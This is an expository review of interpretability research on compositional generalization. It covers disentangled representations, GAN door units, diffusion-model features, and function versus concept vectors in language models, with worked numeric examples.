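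This result differs from that of the decoder that failed with perfect inputs, probably because the networks had different tasks. To report that a shape is a square, a readout can use one number and ignore the position. To draw a square on the right, a decoder must determine which pixels to turn white, and that depends on shape and position together. The decoder never had to learn how "square" and "right" combine, because it could learn what to draw for each combination in the training data.

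*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that even when the inputs were fully disentangled, later layers mixed the properties again, and the networks handled new combinations by superposing pictures they had memorised. They handled new combinations better when their architecture or specially chosen training data forced them to turn each property into a picture-like form before combining it with the others.

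Encoders have a similar problem. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, looked at where highly disentangled networks placed the withheld pictures in activation space. For a square on the right, the activations landed among those for other shapes that the network had seen there. The factorised arrangement of the familiar pictures didn't extend to the withheld ones. So a parallelism score or a transfer test that uses only combinations from the training data could make a representation look more general than it is.

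According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), highly disentangled models still fail on new combinations of properties when one property changes how another appears. For example, the style of a building changes the shape of its doors. This is harder than a case where the properties barely interact, such as floor color, which has little effect on how the walls look.

### How many combinations a network needs

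If separating the properties is not enough, more data might help. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) distinguished the number of pictures from the variety of combinations they contain. They trained image classifiers to report two properties, such as an object's color and shape, and withheld some pairs of these properties from training.

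When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one pair during training, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on new pairs than on familiar ones, even after the researchers quadrupled the number of pictures. This is not a fair test of whether more data helps, because if every square in training is red and every red thing is a square, no number of pictures is enough to determine which label refers to the shape.

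Their experiments on variety are more informative. As the share of possible pairs in training increased, the classifiers went through three phases:

| Pairs in training | Can a probe trained on all pairs read the properties? | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Poorly (below 80%) | Around chance |
| 25–75% | Perfectly | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Perfectly | Above 90% on most sets of pictures |

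The representations were strongly factorised only in the last phase, when the sum of one component per property explained more than 80 percent of their variation. The middle phase resembles the perpendicular version of the door example, except that what the network learned from some combinations partly carries over to others. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test pictures to choose the best moment in training.

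A network that already has a factorised representation needs much less variety. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are then enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right, as long as the components are sufficiently independent. Suppose training includes these six combinations:

- a Gothic door and a Gothic window
- a modern window and a modern arch
- a baroque arch and a baroque door.

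A modern door is missing, but if each property adds its own component, its pattern has to be

modern door = modern window − Gothic window + Gothic door

and all three patterns on the right are in the training data. The same method gives the other two missing combinations. With ten styles and ten objects, 20 combinations would be enough to predict all 100.

A network has to learn the factorised representation from the same limited data, which may include too few combinations of properties. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained *diffusion models*, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, from scratch to draw simple objects with requested properties. When each shape appeared in training with two colors on average, the models got new pairs of shape and color right about 40 percent of the time. With four colors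 per shape, they were right 59 to 100 percent of the time, and with six or more they made no mistakes.

These experiments also test the effect of data quantity more fairly. Adding more pictures of the same training pairs did not consistently help, but adding more pairs did, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Other properties needed training to cover a larger share of the possible pairs than shape and color did. The table gives the accuracy on new pairs for one property of each pair at each level of coverage.

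| Property scored | Combined with | 25% of pairs | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Color | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Shape | Size | 34.4 | 82.5 | 93.7 |
| Shape | Position | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Shape | Number of objects | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Size | Position | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Rotation | Position | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |

When trained on a quarter of the pairs, the models could nearly always draw a familiar shape in a new color, but rarely in a new position. When they had to draw a familiar shape in a new number, the objects usually touched and merged, and training on more of the pairs did not help. This fits Freiesleben's view that having a concept comes in degrees, since the models' ability to draw a square depends on whether the color, position or number is new.

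Sethi and colleagues also requested values outside the range of the training data. In a model trained on size, position, shape and color together, an unfamiliar size did not affect the accuracy of the other three properties. But an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy for shape from 100 to 32 percent and for size from 100 to 79.5 percent, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. Color stayed at 100 percent. Context therefore affected what the network could do, not only its activations, and the dependence between size and position ran in only one direction.

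### Whether new combinations require a factorised representation

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a later paper by the same three researchers who studied variety, proves that a representation must be factorised for new combinations to work, with perpendicular components for different properties. The proof assumes three requirements. The representation must have room for every combination. A linear probe trained on some combinations must be correct on all the others. Probes trained on different sets of combinations must also be equally confident about any given picture, which the paper calls *stability*.

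The stability requirement rules out some representations that handle every new combination correctly, as the tilted version of the door example shows. In that version, a door raises the first unit by 1 in Gothic scenes but only by 0.6 in modern ones. A probe trained on any three of the four points, with its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, always classifies the fourth correctly, both for doors and for style. The training method in the proof ends up at this boundary. But if the modern door is the missing point, it clears the threshold by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the Gothic door. If the Gothic door is missing, the numbers are the other way round, so the representation fails the stability requirement.

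So the proof shows only that a network with a context-entangled representation cannot handle new combinations equally well for every training set. It does not rule out that such a network can handle them. The researchers call stability an idealisation and propose relaxing it in future work. They also assume properties with only two values, linear probes and an encoder that stays the same while the probes change. In practice, the encoder also learns from a limited set of combinations, and this is where the disentangled networks failed.

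They then measured several families of large vision models, including CLIP and DINO, which learns from pictures without captions. The sum of one component per property explained 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The average cosine between two changes in the same property was about 0.54, so they were far from parallel. Changes in different properties were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

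Models with more factorised representations were also more accurate on new combinations. This supports the theory, but the result is partly expected because accuracy was measured with linear probes, which work best on representations that add up linearly. A nonlinear later stage might do well with a less factorised representation.

There are similar results for language. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) trained small language models on artificial commands. It measured how much the representation of a whole command differed from the result of combining its parts by a fixed rule. In experiments that added noise to the training data, this measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations.

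A compositional structure among familiar items may not extend to new ones. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with word2vec, an early program that learns a list of numbers for each word. The list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in training, its list would have stayed arbitrary and the relation would not have held, because word2vec cannot compute a missing list from the others. Larger networks compute their representations, so they could in principle fill such gaps. The paper leaves open how far the explanation applies to them.

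### From artificial pictures to natural ones

The networks that failed on squares or new positions were small and trained on narrow data, such as white shapes on a black background. Large models learn from far more varied data, and the experiments suggest that variety matters most. We can therefore infer little about what a large model can do from the small networks' failures, but they do show that a network can be perfectly accurate on familiar combinations and still fail on new ones.

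Some evidence suggests that natural data won't remove the problem entirely. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible pairs of adjective and noun, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures with captions. Classifiers they trained on the representations of CLIP and DINO did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, but still improved as they added more combinations. Schott and colleagues found that performance dropped further when they moved from simple artificial pictures to more realistic ones. Sethi and colleagues asked eight text-to-image models for specific sizes and numbers of objects. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58 percent of the time. Sethi and colleagues consider how far their findings carry over to natural images an open question.

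These tests of large models have their own weakness, because the researchers controlled the test pictures but not the original training data. If CLIP recognises a blue pill-shaped object, it may have learned to combine blue with that shape, or it may have seen many blue pills in training. It may also fail because the pictures look unlike anything on the web.

Artificial data also let researchers define in advance what counts as an example of a concept. The program that draws the pictures has a setting for "square", so the same rule defines squares on the left and on the right. No such rule exists for doors in natural data. If a network treats the entrance of a tent differently from the door of a church, it may have failed to recognise a door in a new context, or it may exclude tent entrances from the concept, as some people would. Researchers have to decide whether a tent entrance is a door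 before they can count the difference as an error.

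## Interventions on an image generator that draws doors

The door example comes from an experiment in which Bau and colleagues switched on a fixed set of units inside an image generator and recorded where doors appeared. They first described the experiment in *GAN Dissection* and ran a revised version for their 2020 paper.

The generator is one of the two networks in a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. It draws pictures, the other network classifies pictures as drawn or real, and training adjusts the generator so that the other network makes more mistakes. This generator learned from 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors, without labels for doors or any other object. It turns 512 random numbers into a picture 256 pixels wide and high, in 15 layers. The fourth layer has 512 units, and each has a separate activation at every position of an 8-by-8 grid, so each position corresponds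 to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. There is no picture yet at this layer, so if an active unit has anything to do with doors, it helps to produce them rather than detect them.

### Matching units to objects

To find out which units go with which objects, Bau and colleagues used a method they call *network dissection*. They generate many pictures and have a second network, trained on labelled photographs, mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object. For each unit, they also mark the region where its activation exceeds a threshold. The score for a unit and an object is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area:

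IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where *A* is the set of pixels at which the unit is above its threshold and *B* is the set of pixels that belong to the object, over all the pictures. (IoU stands for "intersection over union".) If a unit is above its threshold at 1,000 pixels, doors cover 600, and 320 pixels are in both regions, the score is 320/1,280, or 0.25.

The choice of threshold affects the score. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues set the threshold so that each unit exceeds it at 1 percent of positions. If doors cover only a quarter of a percent of the pictures, even a unit that is active on every door can't score above 0.25. This may explain part of the low overlap between unit 150 and airplanes, which are rare in photographs of scenes. *GAN Dissection* avoids the problem by choosing, for each unit and object, the threshold at which the unit's activity is most informative about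 the object. Both versions rely on the second network to locate objects, and that network's average overlap with human labels was only 23.4 percent for objects.

### Forcing the door units on

For the 2020 experiment, the researchers took the 20 units of the fourth layer that overlapped most with doors. At one position of the grid, they replaced these units' activations with their thresholds, which are high values for those units, and left the other 492 units unchanged. The later layers then finished the picture. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels.

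Doors appeared easily on buildings, and most easily where there was already a window. They almost never appeared on trees or in the sky. The new doors had a size, position and style that suited the building. On their project website, Bau and colleagues describe the same units producing a big, heavy door facing left on a large stone wall and a small curtain door facing right on a little hut. Where the building already had a door, the insertion could enlarge it, so some of the new door pixels are part of existing doors.

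*GAN Dissection* had reported the same pattern with a different choice of units. There the researchers looked for the units with the largest causal effect on doors, defined as

effect = average door area with the units forced on − average door area with the units forced to zero

and set them to their average activation at places where the generator draws doors. Since both versions gave the same pattern, it doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers picked the units or on the exact level they used. But the search for causal units concentrated on places that already had a door or where one could appear if all 512 units took their average values for doors. This favoured units that work on buildings. The failure on trees is therefore a result about those 20 units, and some other pattern in the fourth layer might still draw a door there.

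### Trees and windows

The researchers also switched off the 20 units that overlapped most with trees by setting them to zero. The area of trees in 10,000 pictures fell by 53.3 percent. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The 20 units help to draw trees, but other units must too, since nearly half of the tree area remained.

Unit 314, a window unit in a different generator, one that draws kitchens, was less reliable. The researchers could tell pictures with large windows from pictures without them 78.2 percent of the time by checking whether the unit exceeded a threshold. But the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, so anyone monitoring it to predict windows would miss many of them.

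The effect of switching off a few units also varies between generators. In *GAN Dissection*, switching off 20 window units in a conference-room generator removed most windows from its pictures. The same procedure, applied to a bedroom generator's own window units, mostly made windows smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can't easily leave out objects that define a type of scene, such as windows in bedrooms or chairs in conference rooms. But the two generators are separate networks, so the comparison doesn't show that one network represents windows differently in different rooms.

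The insertions show that the 20 units are enough to produce a door in a suitable place, but not that the generator uses all of these units, or the same ones, whenever it draws a door by itself.

### What a fixed signal can show

The experiment shows that a representation can vary with context in one sense: its pattern stays constant while its effect varies. The researchers inserted the same numbers each time, and those numbers contained no information about the building in the picture. The differences that made one door heavy and another small must have come from the other activations, which do carry information about the building, and from the way later layers combined them with the door signal. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that the pattern representing a door depends on the building.

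The results also don't establish the opposite conclusion, that the generator's own door signal is the same in every building. Suppose only two units matter. Unit A is active when the generator draws a door in a stone wall, and unit B when it draws one in a wooden wall. Later layers draw a stone door if A is on and the surroundings are stone, and a wooden door if B is on and the surroundings are wood. Both units' activity overlaps with doors, so a researcher would pick both and force them on everywhere. Stone walls would get stone doors, wooden walls would get wooden doors, and trees would get nothing. This network would therefore produce the results Bau and colleagues found, even though its two door signals have nothing in common.

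To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the 20 units while the generator draws doors undisturbed. They could then compute the parallelism score for doors in different styles of building. In the example with two units, the score is 0 because a door adds (1, 0) in stone and (0, 1) in wood. A common door signal would give a score near 1.

They could also copy the natural activations of the 20 units from a door in a stone church to the wall of a wooden hut. This would show whether the signal works in both settings and where the door's style comes from. If a heavy stone door appeared on the hut, that would mean the signal carries style, while a wooden door would mean the style comes from elsewhere. Forcing the units to a fixed average can't distinguish these cases.

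### A general concept or a request

If the natural signal did turn out to be the same everywhere, there would be a good case for the website's description of the units as switching on "the concept of a 'door'". One signal works in many buildings, including combinations of door and wall that may never have appeared in the generator's training data, and it causes doors instead of merely accompanying them. The lack of doors in the sky also fits this description, since doors don't belong there.

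*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a talk, uses another description, "a request for a door", which later layers can override. On this reading, the 20 units contain very little information about doors. They are like the letter D on an architect's plan, which shows where to put a door but not what a door is or how to make one. The later layers contain the knowledge that doors reach the ground, fit the wall and don't belong on trees.

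The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they can both fit the same measurements. For Fodor, a signal that always pushes the generator toward drawing a door and combines freely with signals for walls is close to what a concept should be, even if it contains no description of doors. Someone who equates concepts with abilities would credit the whole generator, not the 20 units, with a grasp of doors.

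The best place for a new door was on top of a window, so the generator's door units may stand for an opening near the ground, with the surroundings determining what kind of opening it becomes. The published counts of door pixels can't exclude this. Researchers would also need to count new windows, arches and gates. If the same signal from these units produced doors in some walls and arches in others, "door" would be the wrong label for it.

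Inserting the door signal among trees is the most informative test, because the generator may represent a door there and then suppress it. If it never represents one there, the signal stands for a door only in some surroundings. *On the Units of GANs* comes close to testing this by measuring how much an insertion changes the activations in each later layer. The change grows up to the twelfth layer, and in the fourteenth it is larger near buildings than near trees and sky. But the paper measures only the size of the change, and a large change may have nothing to do with doors.

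A better measurement would use a probe for each later layer, trained to recognise doors that the generator draws on buildings by itself. Researchers would then insert the door signal on a tree and apply the probes. If the probes detected a door in the fifth to eighth layers but not in later ones, the network would have represented the unusual combination and then suppressed it, which would also be evidence that it meets Evans's Generality Constraint. If the probes never detected a door, the request reading would be more plausible. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a probe trained on buildings might miss a door on a tree even if the network had represented it.

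Newer generators, too, may retain knowledge of an object they don't draw. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) examines models that researchers have altered to stop them drawing, say, dogs. It distinguishes methods that suppress the model's ability to draw a dog from methods that only guide it away from dogs, which may leave its knowledge intact. Bau and colleagues said in 2019 that they did not know how the church generator suppressed the signal for a door in the sky.

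### Later image generators

Most image generators that researchers have studied since then are diffusion models, which usually draw from a written prompt. Their single units are harder to interpret, so researchers tend to insert features from a sparse autoencoder instead. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler, Bau and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, which can draw a picture in a single step, and built a tool for painting a feature onto part of a picture. They found that one block mainly affects composition, another adds details, and a third supplies color, texture and style, but they were less sure what the fourth does.

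This division of labour fits the explanation that the church generator's later layers fill in style. Like the door units, the features for details depend on context. Surkov and colleagues found that these features edit a picture well when the surroundings are relevant, but that activating them with an empty prompt produces abstract images.

The researchers also ran a version of the transplant test. They gave the model two prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with a bunny, and moved features from the pig to the bunny while the model was drawing. The result had visible traits of both animals. For eight of nine kinds of edit, moving features changed the picture in the intended way more efficiently than moving the activations of single units. However, the two prompts always described nearly the same scene, so the researchers never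 tested the features in an unfamiliar setting. To answer the door question, they would need to move a door between very different buildings.

*D-Scope* (2026) adds evidence that a single feature can be enough. The researchers computed a reference direction from a diffusion model's activations before and after changes such as giving a table a wooden surface. Inserting one feature in a chosen region of the model had most of the effect of that direction. Like the insertion of the door units, this shows what effect a signal can have but doesn't show when the model uses it.

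The images that activate a feature can differ from the images it produces when forced on. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature for diagonal compositions. Images optimised to activate it contained clear diagonal strokes, but when the researchers forced the feature on, the model drew generic pictures without consistent diagonal structure. To measure activity directly, Surkov and colleagues had a language model write a caption for each feature in the composition block, then generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to that caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of these pictures on average, compared with 6 percent for a random baseline. Some of the misses may be due to poor captions, or to pictures that didn't match their prompts. Any remaining misses resemble the kitchen windows that appeared without unit 314, because the concept is present but the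 feature is inactive.

When researchers intervene also matters. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, running it for 50 steps per picture. Inserting features for a bee, a book or a dog in the early steps moved the object to a chosen quarter of the picture. In the middle steps, inserting features no longer changed the layout, but those for a book turned a tea cup into a book. A feature for cartoons rearranged the scene in the early steps, changed the style in the middle steps, and altered only fine texture in the final steps.

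Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each stage and matched features between stages by the similarity of their labels, so the inserted signal was not the same at every stage. Its effect may have changed because the model was at a different stage, because the signal was different, or both. The model's treatment of churches also changed during generation. In one example, the region they could identify as "church" covered the whole building halfway through, but left out the doors and windows at the end, probably because more specific features had replaced it there.

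A network's representation of a concept may stay the same even when the effect of inserting that concept changes with context. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) inserted visual concepts into language models that accept pictures. The models named the inserted concept more often when given a natural scene than when given a blank white image, although the blank image gave the largest boost to the score for the concept's name. The paper takes this to suggest that the models' encoding of visual concepts depends on context. But if the inserted signal was the same in both cases, the comparison shows only that the signal's effect depends on context, as with the doors. Variation in the finished picture doesn't show that the representation changed either. *Consistent text-to-image generation via scene de-contextualization* (2025) deals with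 generators that change a person's clothing or posture when the prompt describes a new scene, which could happen whether or not the signal for the person changes.

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a fixed signal and one that varies with context. The researchers trained small diffusion models to draw two colored shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models received a fixed random list of numbers for each word, along with the word's position. Others received lists from T5, a language model whose list for each word depends on the whole sentence. Both kinds of model learned the task about equally well, but in different ways.

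With fixed lists, one component of the model used the word for the spatial relation to mark a region of the picture. A second component then used the word for the shape to draw that shape in the marked region, whatever the relation was. Switching off the first component reduced accuracy on spatial relations from 67 to 33 percent, and switching off the second reduced accuracy on shapes from 90 to 76 percent.

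With T5, hiding the word for the relation made little difference, because the model got the relation mainly from the second shape word. That word's list of numbers varied with the rest of the sentence, but in a fairly orderly way. A sum of one component each for the two shapes, the second shape's color and the relation explained 73 percent of its variation. When the researchers subtracted the component for "lower left" and added three times the component for "lower right", the object moved accordingly and kept its shape and color.

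Small changes to the wording then separated the two kinds of model. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the correct spatial relation.

| Form of prompt | Fixed lists | Lists from T5 |
|---|---|---|
| red square is above blue circle | 84 | 81 |
| red square is above the blue circle | 86 | 50 |
| the red square is above the blue circle | 83 | 53 |
| red square above blue circle | 82 | 61 |
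| red square above the blue circle | 84 | 40 |

The models with T5 still drew the right shapes at least 85 percent of the time, but put them in the wrong places. Wang and colleagues think that the extra word slightly changes T5's list for the shape, and that the model treats this change as information about position.

The experiment shows that two networks can do equally well in familiar settings even though only one depends on a signal that irrelevant context can disturb. It also shows that an entangled signal can have a mostly additive structure and still fail when a single harmless word changes. The models were small and the task was simple, and more varied training prompts might have removed the weakness.

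## Whether the invariant parts of a language model are the ones that act

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked separately for internal signals that are the same wherever opposites come up and for signals that make a language model produce opposites. They found the two mostly in different parts of the model, though we might expect a model that has a concept of opposites to have one signal with both properties.

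The researchers used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each prompt gave a few examples of one relation, such as "hot" paired with "cold", and then a new word for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. They ran the prompts through two Llama models and two Qwen models.

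### Two ways to choose attention heads

A language model holds a list of activations for each word, or piece of a word, in its input. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from one position in the input to another, for instance from the examples in a prompt to the place where the answer must come. Each layer has dozens of heads, and the model adds their outputs to the activations.

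To find the heads that cause correct answers, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded each head's average output on intact prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". Then they ran the model on a scrambled prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", and replaced one head's output with the recorded average. The head's effect is

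effect = *P*(correct answer, with the replacement) − *P*(correct answer, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 5 to 30 percent, the effect is 0.25.

To find the heads that represent a relation the same way in every format, they used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, then measured how well these cosines matched a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its outputs for prompts that share a relation, such as antonyms, are more similar to each other than to its outputs for other relations, whatever the format.

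In earlier work, Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects to get a *function vector*. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the heads with the best similarity scores and call the result a *concept vector*.

The two methods chose different heads. The table shows how many heads appeared in both rankings.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
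|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The two rankings differ most clearly at the top, where the heads that matter most for one property are not the ones that matter most for the other. The rankings are still related, because the two sets of 100 heads shared 28, while two random sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

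The vectors also differed. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while those for different relations in the same question format had an average cosine of 0.90. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer doesn't fully explain the grouping. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, which is partly to be expected because the researchers chose the heads for that property.

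### From "salty" to "sweet"

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two examples of English-to-French translation. The model usually continued with a translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49 percent probability to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the activations. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points.

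| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works slightly better when its source matches the new prompt. The function vector from French prompts still leads to an antonym, but in French ("su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*). The function vector from multiple-choice prompts leads to the bracket that comes before an answer letter. All three concept vectors lead to "sweet".

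The example is favourable because the researchers tuned the strength of the vectors on antonym prompts. Across all the relations, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from matching prompts, but their effects depended less on which prompts they came from. Concept vectors also don't seem to be tied to English. When the ambiguous prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym.

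### What a low similarity leaves open

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", not a general "antonym". They reason that if function vectors contained a shared antonym direction, the cosine would reveal it. But that need not happen if the format has a much larger effect on the activations than the relation does. Consider four units, one for each relation and format:

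| Vector | Antonym | Synonym | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Synonym, open-ended | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Synonym, multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The cosine is 0.9 between the two open-ended vectors and 0.1 between the two antonym vectors. These numbers resemble Llama's, yet the representation is perfectly factorised. Subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector gives 1, −1, 0, 0 in both formats, so a measure based on differences, like the parallelism score, would be 1. This structure would also explain the bracket, since adding the multiple-choice antonym vector to an open-ended prompt adds three times as much "multiple choice" as "antonym". The example doesn't show that Llama's function vectors have this structure, but it is consistent with the reported cosines.

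In another of their own experiments, the researchers copied head outputs between prompt formats in Llama 3.1 70B, and the results suggest that the causal heads do carry something general. Copying outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.23 for a single head, even though the vectors from the two formats are nearly perpendicular. Copying in the other direction had almost no effect (0.02). In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included at least one of the original causal heads and none of the concept heads.

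Similarity is a poor guide to function in other experiments too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors by taking a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracting its activations on prompts without them. There were 12 tasks with eight wordings each, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors produced the right answer 73.8 percent of the time on the wording they came from and 74.4 percent on the others. Vectors for translation into Spanish transferred less well, with accuracy falling from 83.3 to 65.6 percent. Across six models, the cosine between two vectors explained at most 1.1 percent of the variation in transfer beyond what the task explained. None of the wordings was multiple choice, so the study doesn't test the hardest case for Opiełka and colleagues.

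Even the causal heads can change with how a prompt presents a task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that gave examples with prompts that gave instructions, across many tasks. In one task, the model either saw examples of countries and their capitals or was told to name the capital. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, examples and instructions had only four in common in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and seven in two smaller models. Every format that Opiełka and colleagues tested used examples, which may be why the same causal heads kept appearing.

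### A definition, and two concepts that fail it

In an earlier study, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, gave a formal definition of what they were looking for. Let *x* be an input that expresses a concept, and let *t* be any change, such as a change of language or format, that preserves the concept. The network's encoding *f* has *conceptual invariance* if

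*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every such *t*. For a disentangled representation, Higgins and colleagues required the encoding to change in step with the world. Here it has to stay the same.

The condition is too easy to meet by itself, because a network that gave the same output for every input would satisfy it. We also have to require different encodings for different concepts. The condition is also too hard to meet exactly, and no vector in the study did so. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. That difference mattered for steering, where concept vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English prompts, but those from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

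The researchers also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". One task asked for the neighbouring item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. Two others used rows of symbols. In ". a c . \* b . d", for example, the answer for "previous" is "c", the last letter before the asterisk. No head had a similarity score above 0.16 for these concepts, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 98 percent of the list questions and 62 percent of the symbol questions correctly.

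Opiełka and colleagues think that the model solves each task in its own way and therefore generalises badly. They tested this with puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", using alphabets in the usual order and in altered orders. Accuracy fell from 35 percent with the ordinary alphabet to 10 percent after a small change and zero after large ones. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak because there were only 20 puzzles per alphabet and the model failed most of them even in the ordinary one. The similarity analysis could also have missed a nonlinear representation, as the researchers acknowledge. And it isn't obvious that "the day before Tuesday" and "the last letter to the left of the asterisk" involve the same concept of "previous", since a person could easily learn one task without seeing its connection to the other.

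### One concept in many languages

Translation offers a cleaner test, because "book" and *livre* clearly mean the same thing. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a prompt to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. At the position of that word, they replaced the activations with those for "book", averaged over five prompts for translating it between other pairs of languages. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "book". In tests with 200 pairs of prompts, the average worked better than activations from a single pair of languages. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models.

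Dumas and colleagues argue that averaging would produce an incoherent mixture if each language had its own entangled version of a concept. This argument rules out a separate translation route for every pair of languages, but it doesn't show that the versions share a component. Suppose "book" switches on unit A when the input is German and unit B when it is Dutch, and a later stage adds the two units. The average has each unit at half strength, so the sum is the same as for either language alone. The experiment therefore shows that later processing treats the patterns alike, which matters most for the door question.

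Some of the improvement from averaging comes from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word rather than from translating better. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a small model for European languages, and had native speakers examine the results. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over languages without this ambiguity moved the translation from "avocado" to the expected "attorney".

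Their results still support a shared representation. From early in training, inserting the averaged activations gave translations about as accurate as ordinary ones, or better, for most language pairs. But the benefit was largest when the output language was English and smallest when it was Russian, and the method often failed for rare words. The model thus seems to represent familiar nouns in a shared format that connects to some languages better than to others.

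Grammar shows a similar mixture. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for number, gender, tense and other properties in 23 languages. One feature was among the 32 most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of grammatical probes to 61 percent in Llama 3, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64 percent. These results show only what the probes relied on, but Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change the grammar of the model's translations.

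The most direct evidence comes from Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They used pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". For each language, they searched for one direction along which replacing the first sentence's value with the second's should make the model follow "The man near the cabinet" with "are". They then tried each direction on other languages. They tested 15 languages, four models and three grammatical constructions, though not every language has every construction.

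The directions worked much better in other languages than in control tests that used unrelated words or a different construction. They worked best between languages with similar grammar, and this held at all nine sentence positions the researchers analysed. The search selected directions only for their causal effect in one language, but they were also fairly general, so the same components are sometimes both causal and general. But generality is a matter of degree, as it was for the image models that could draw a familiar shape in a new color but not in a new position.

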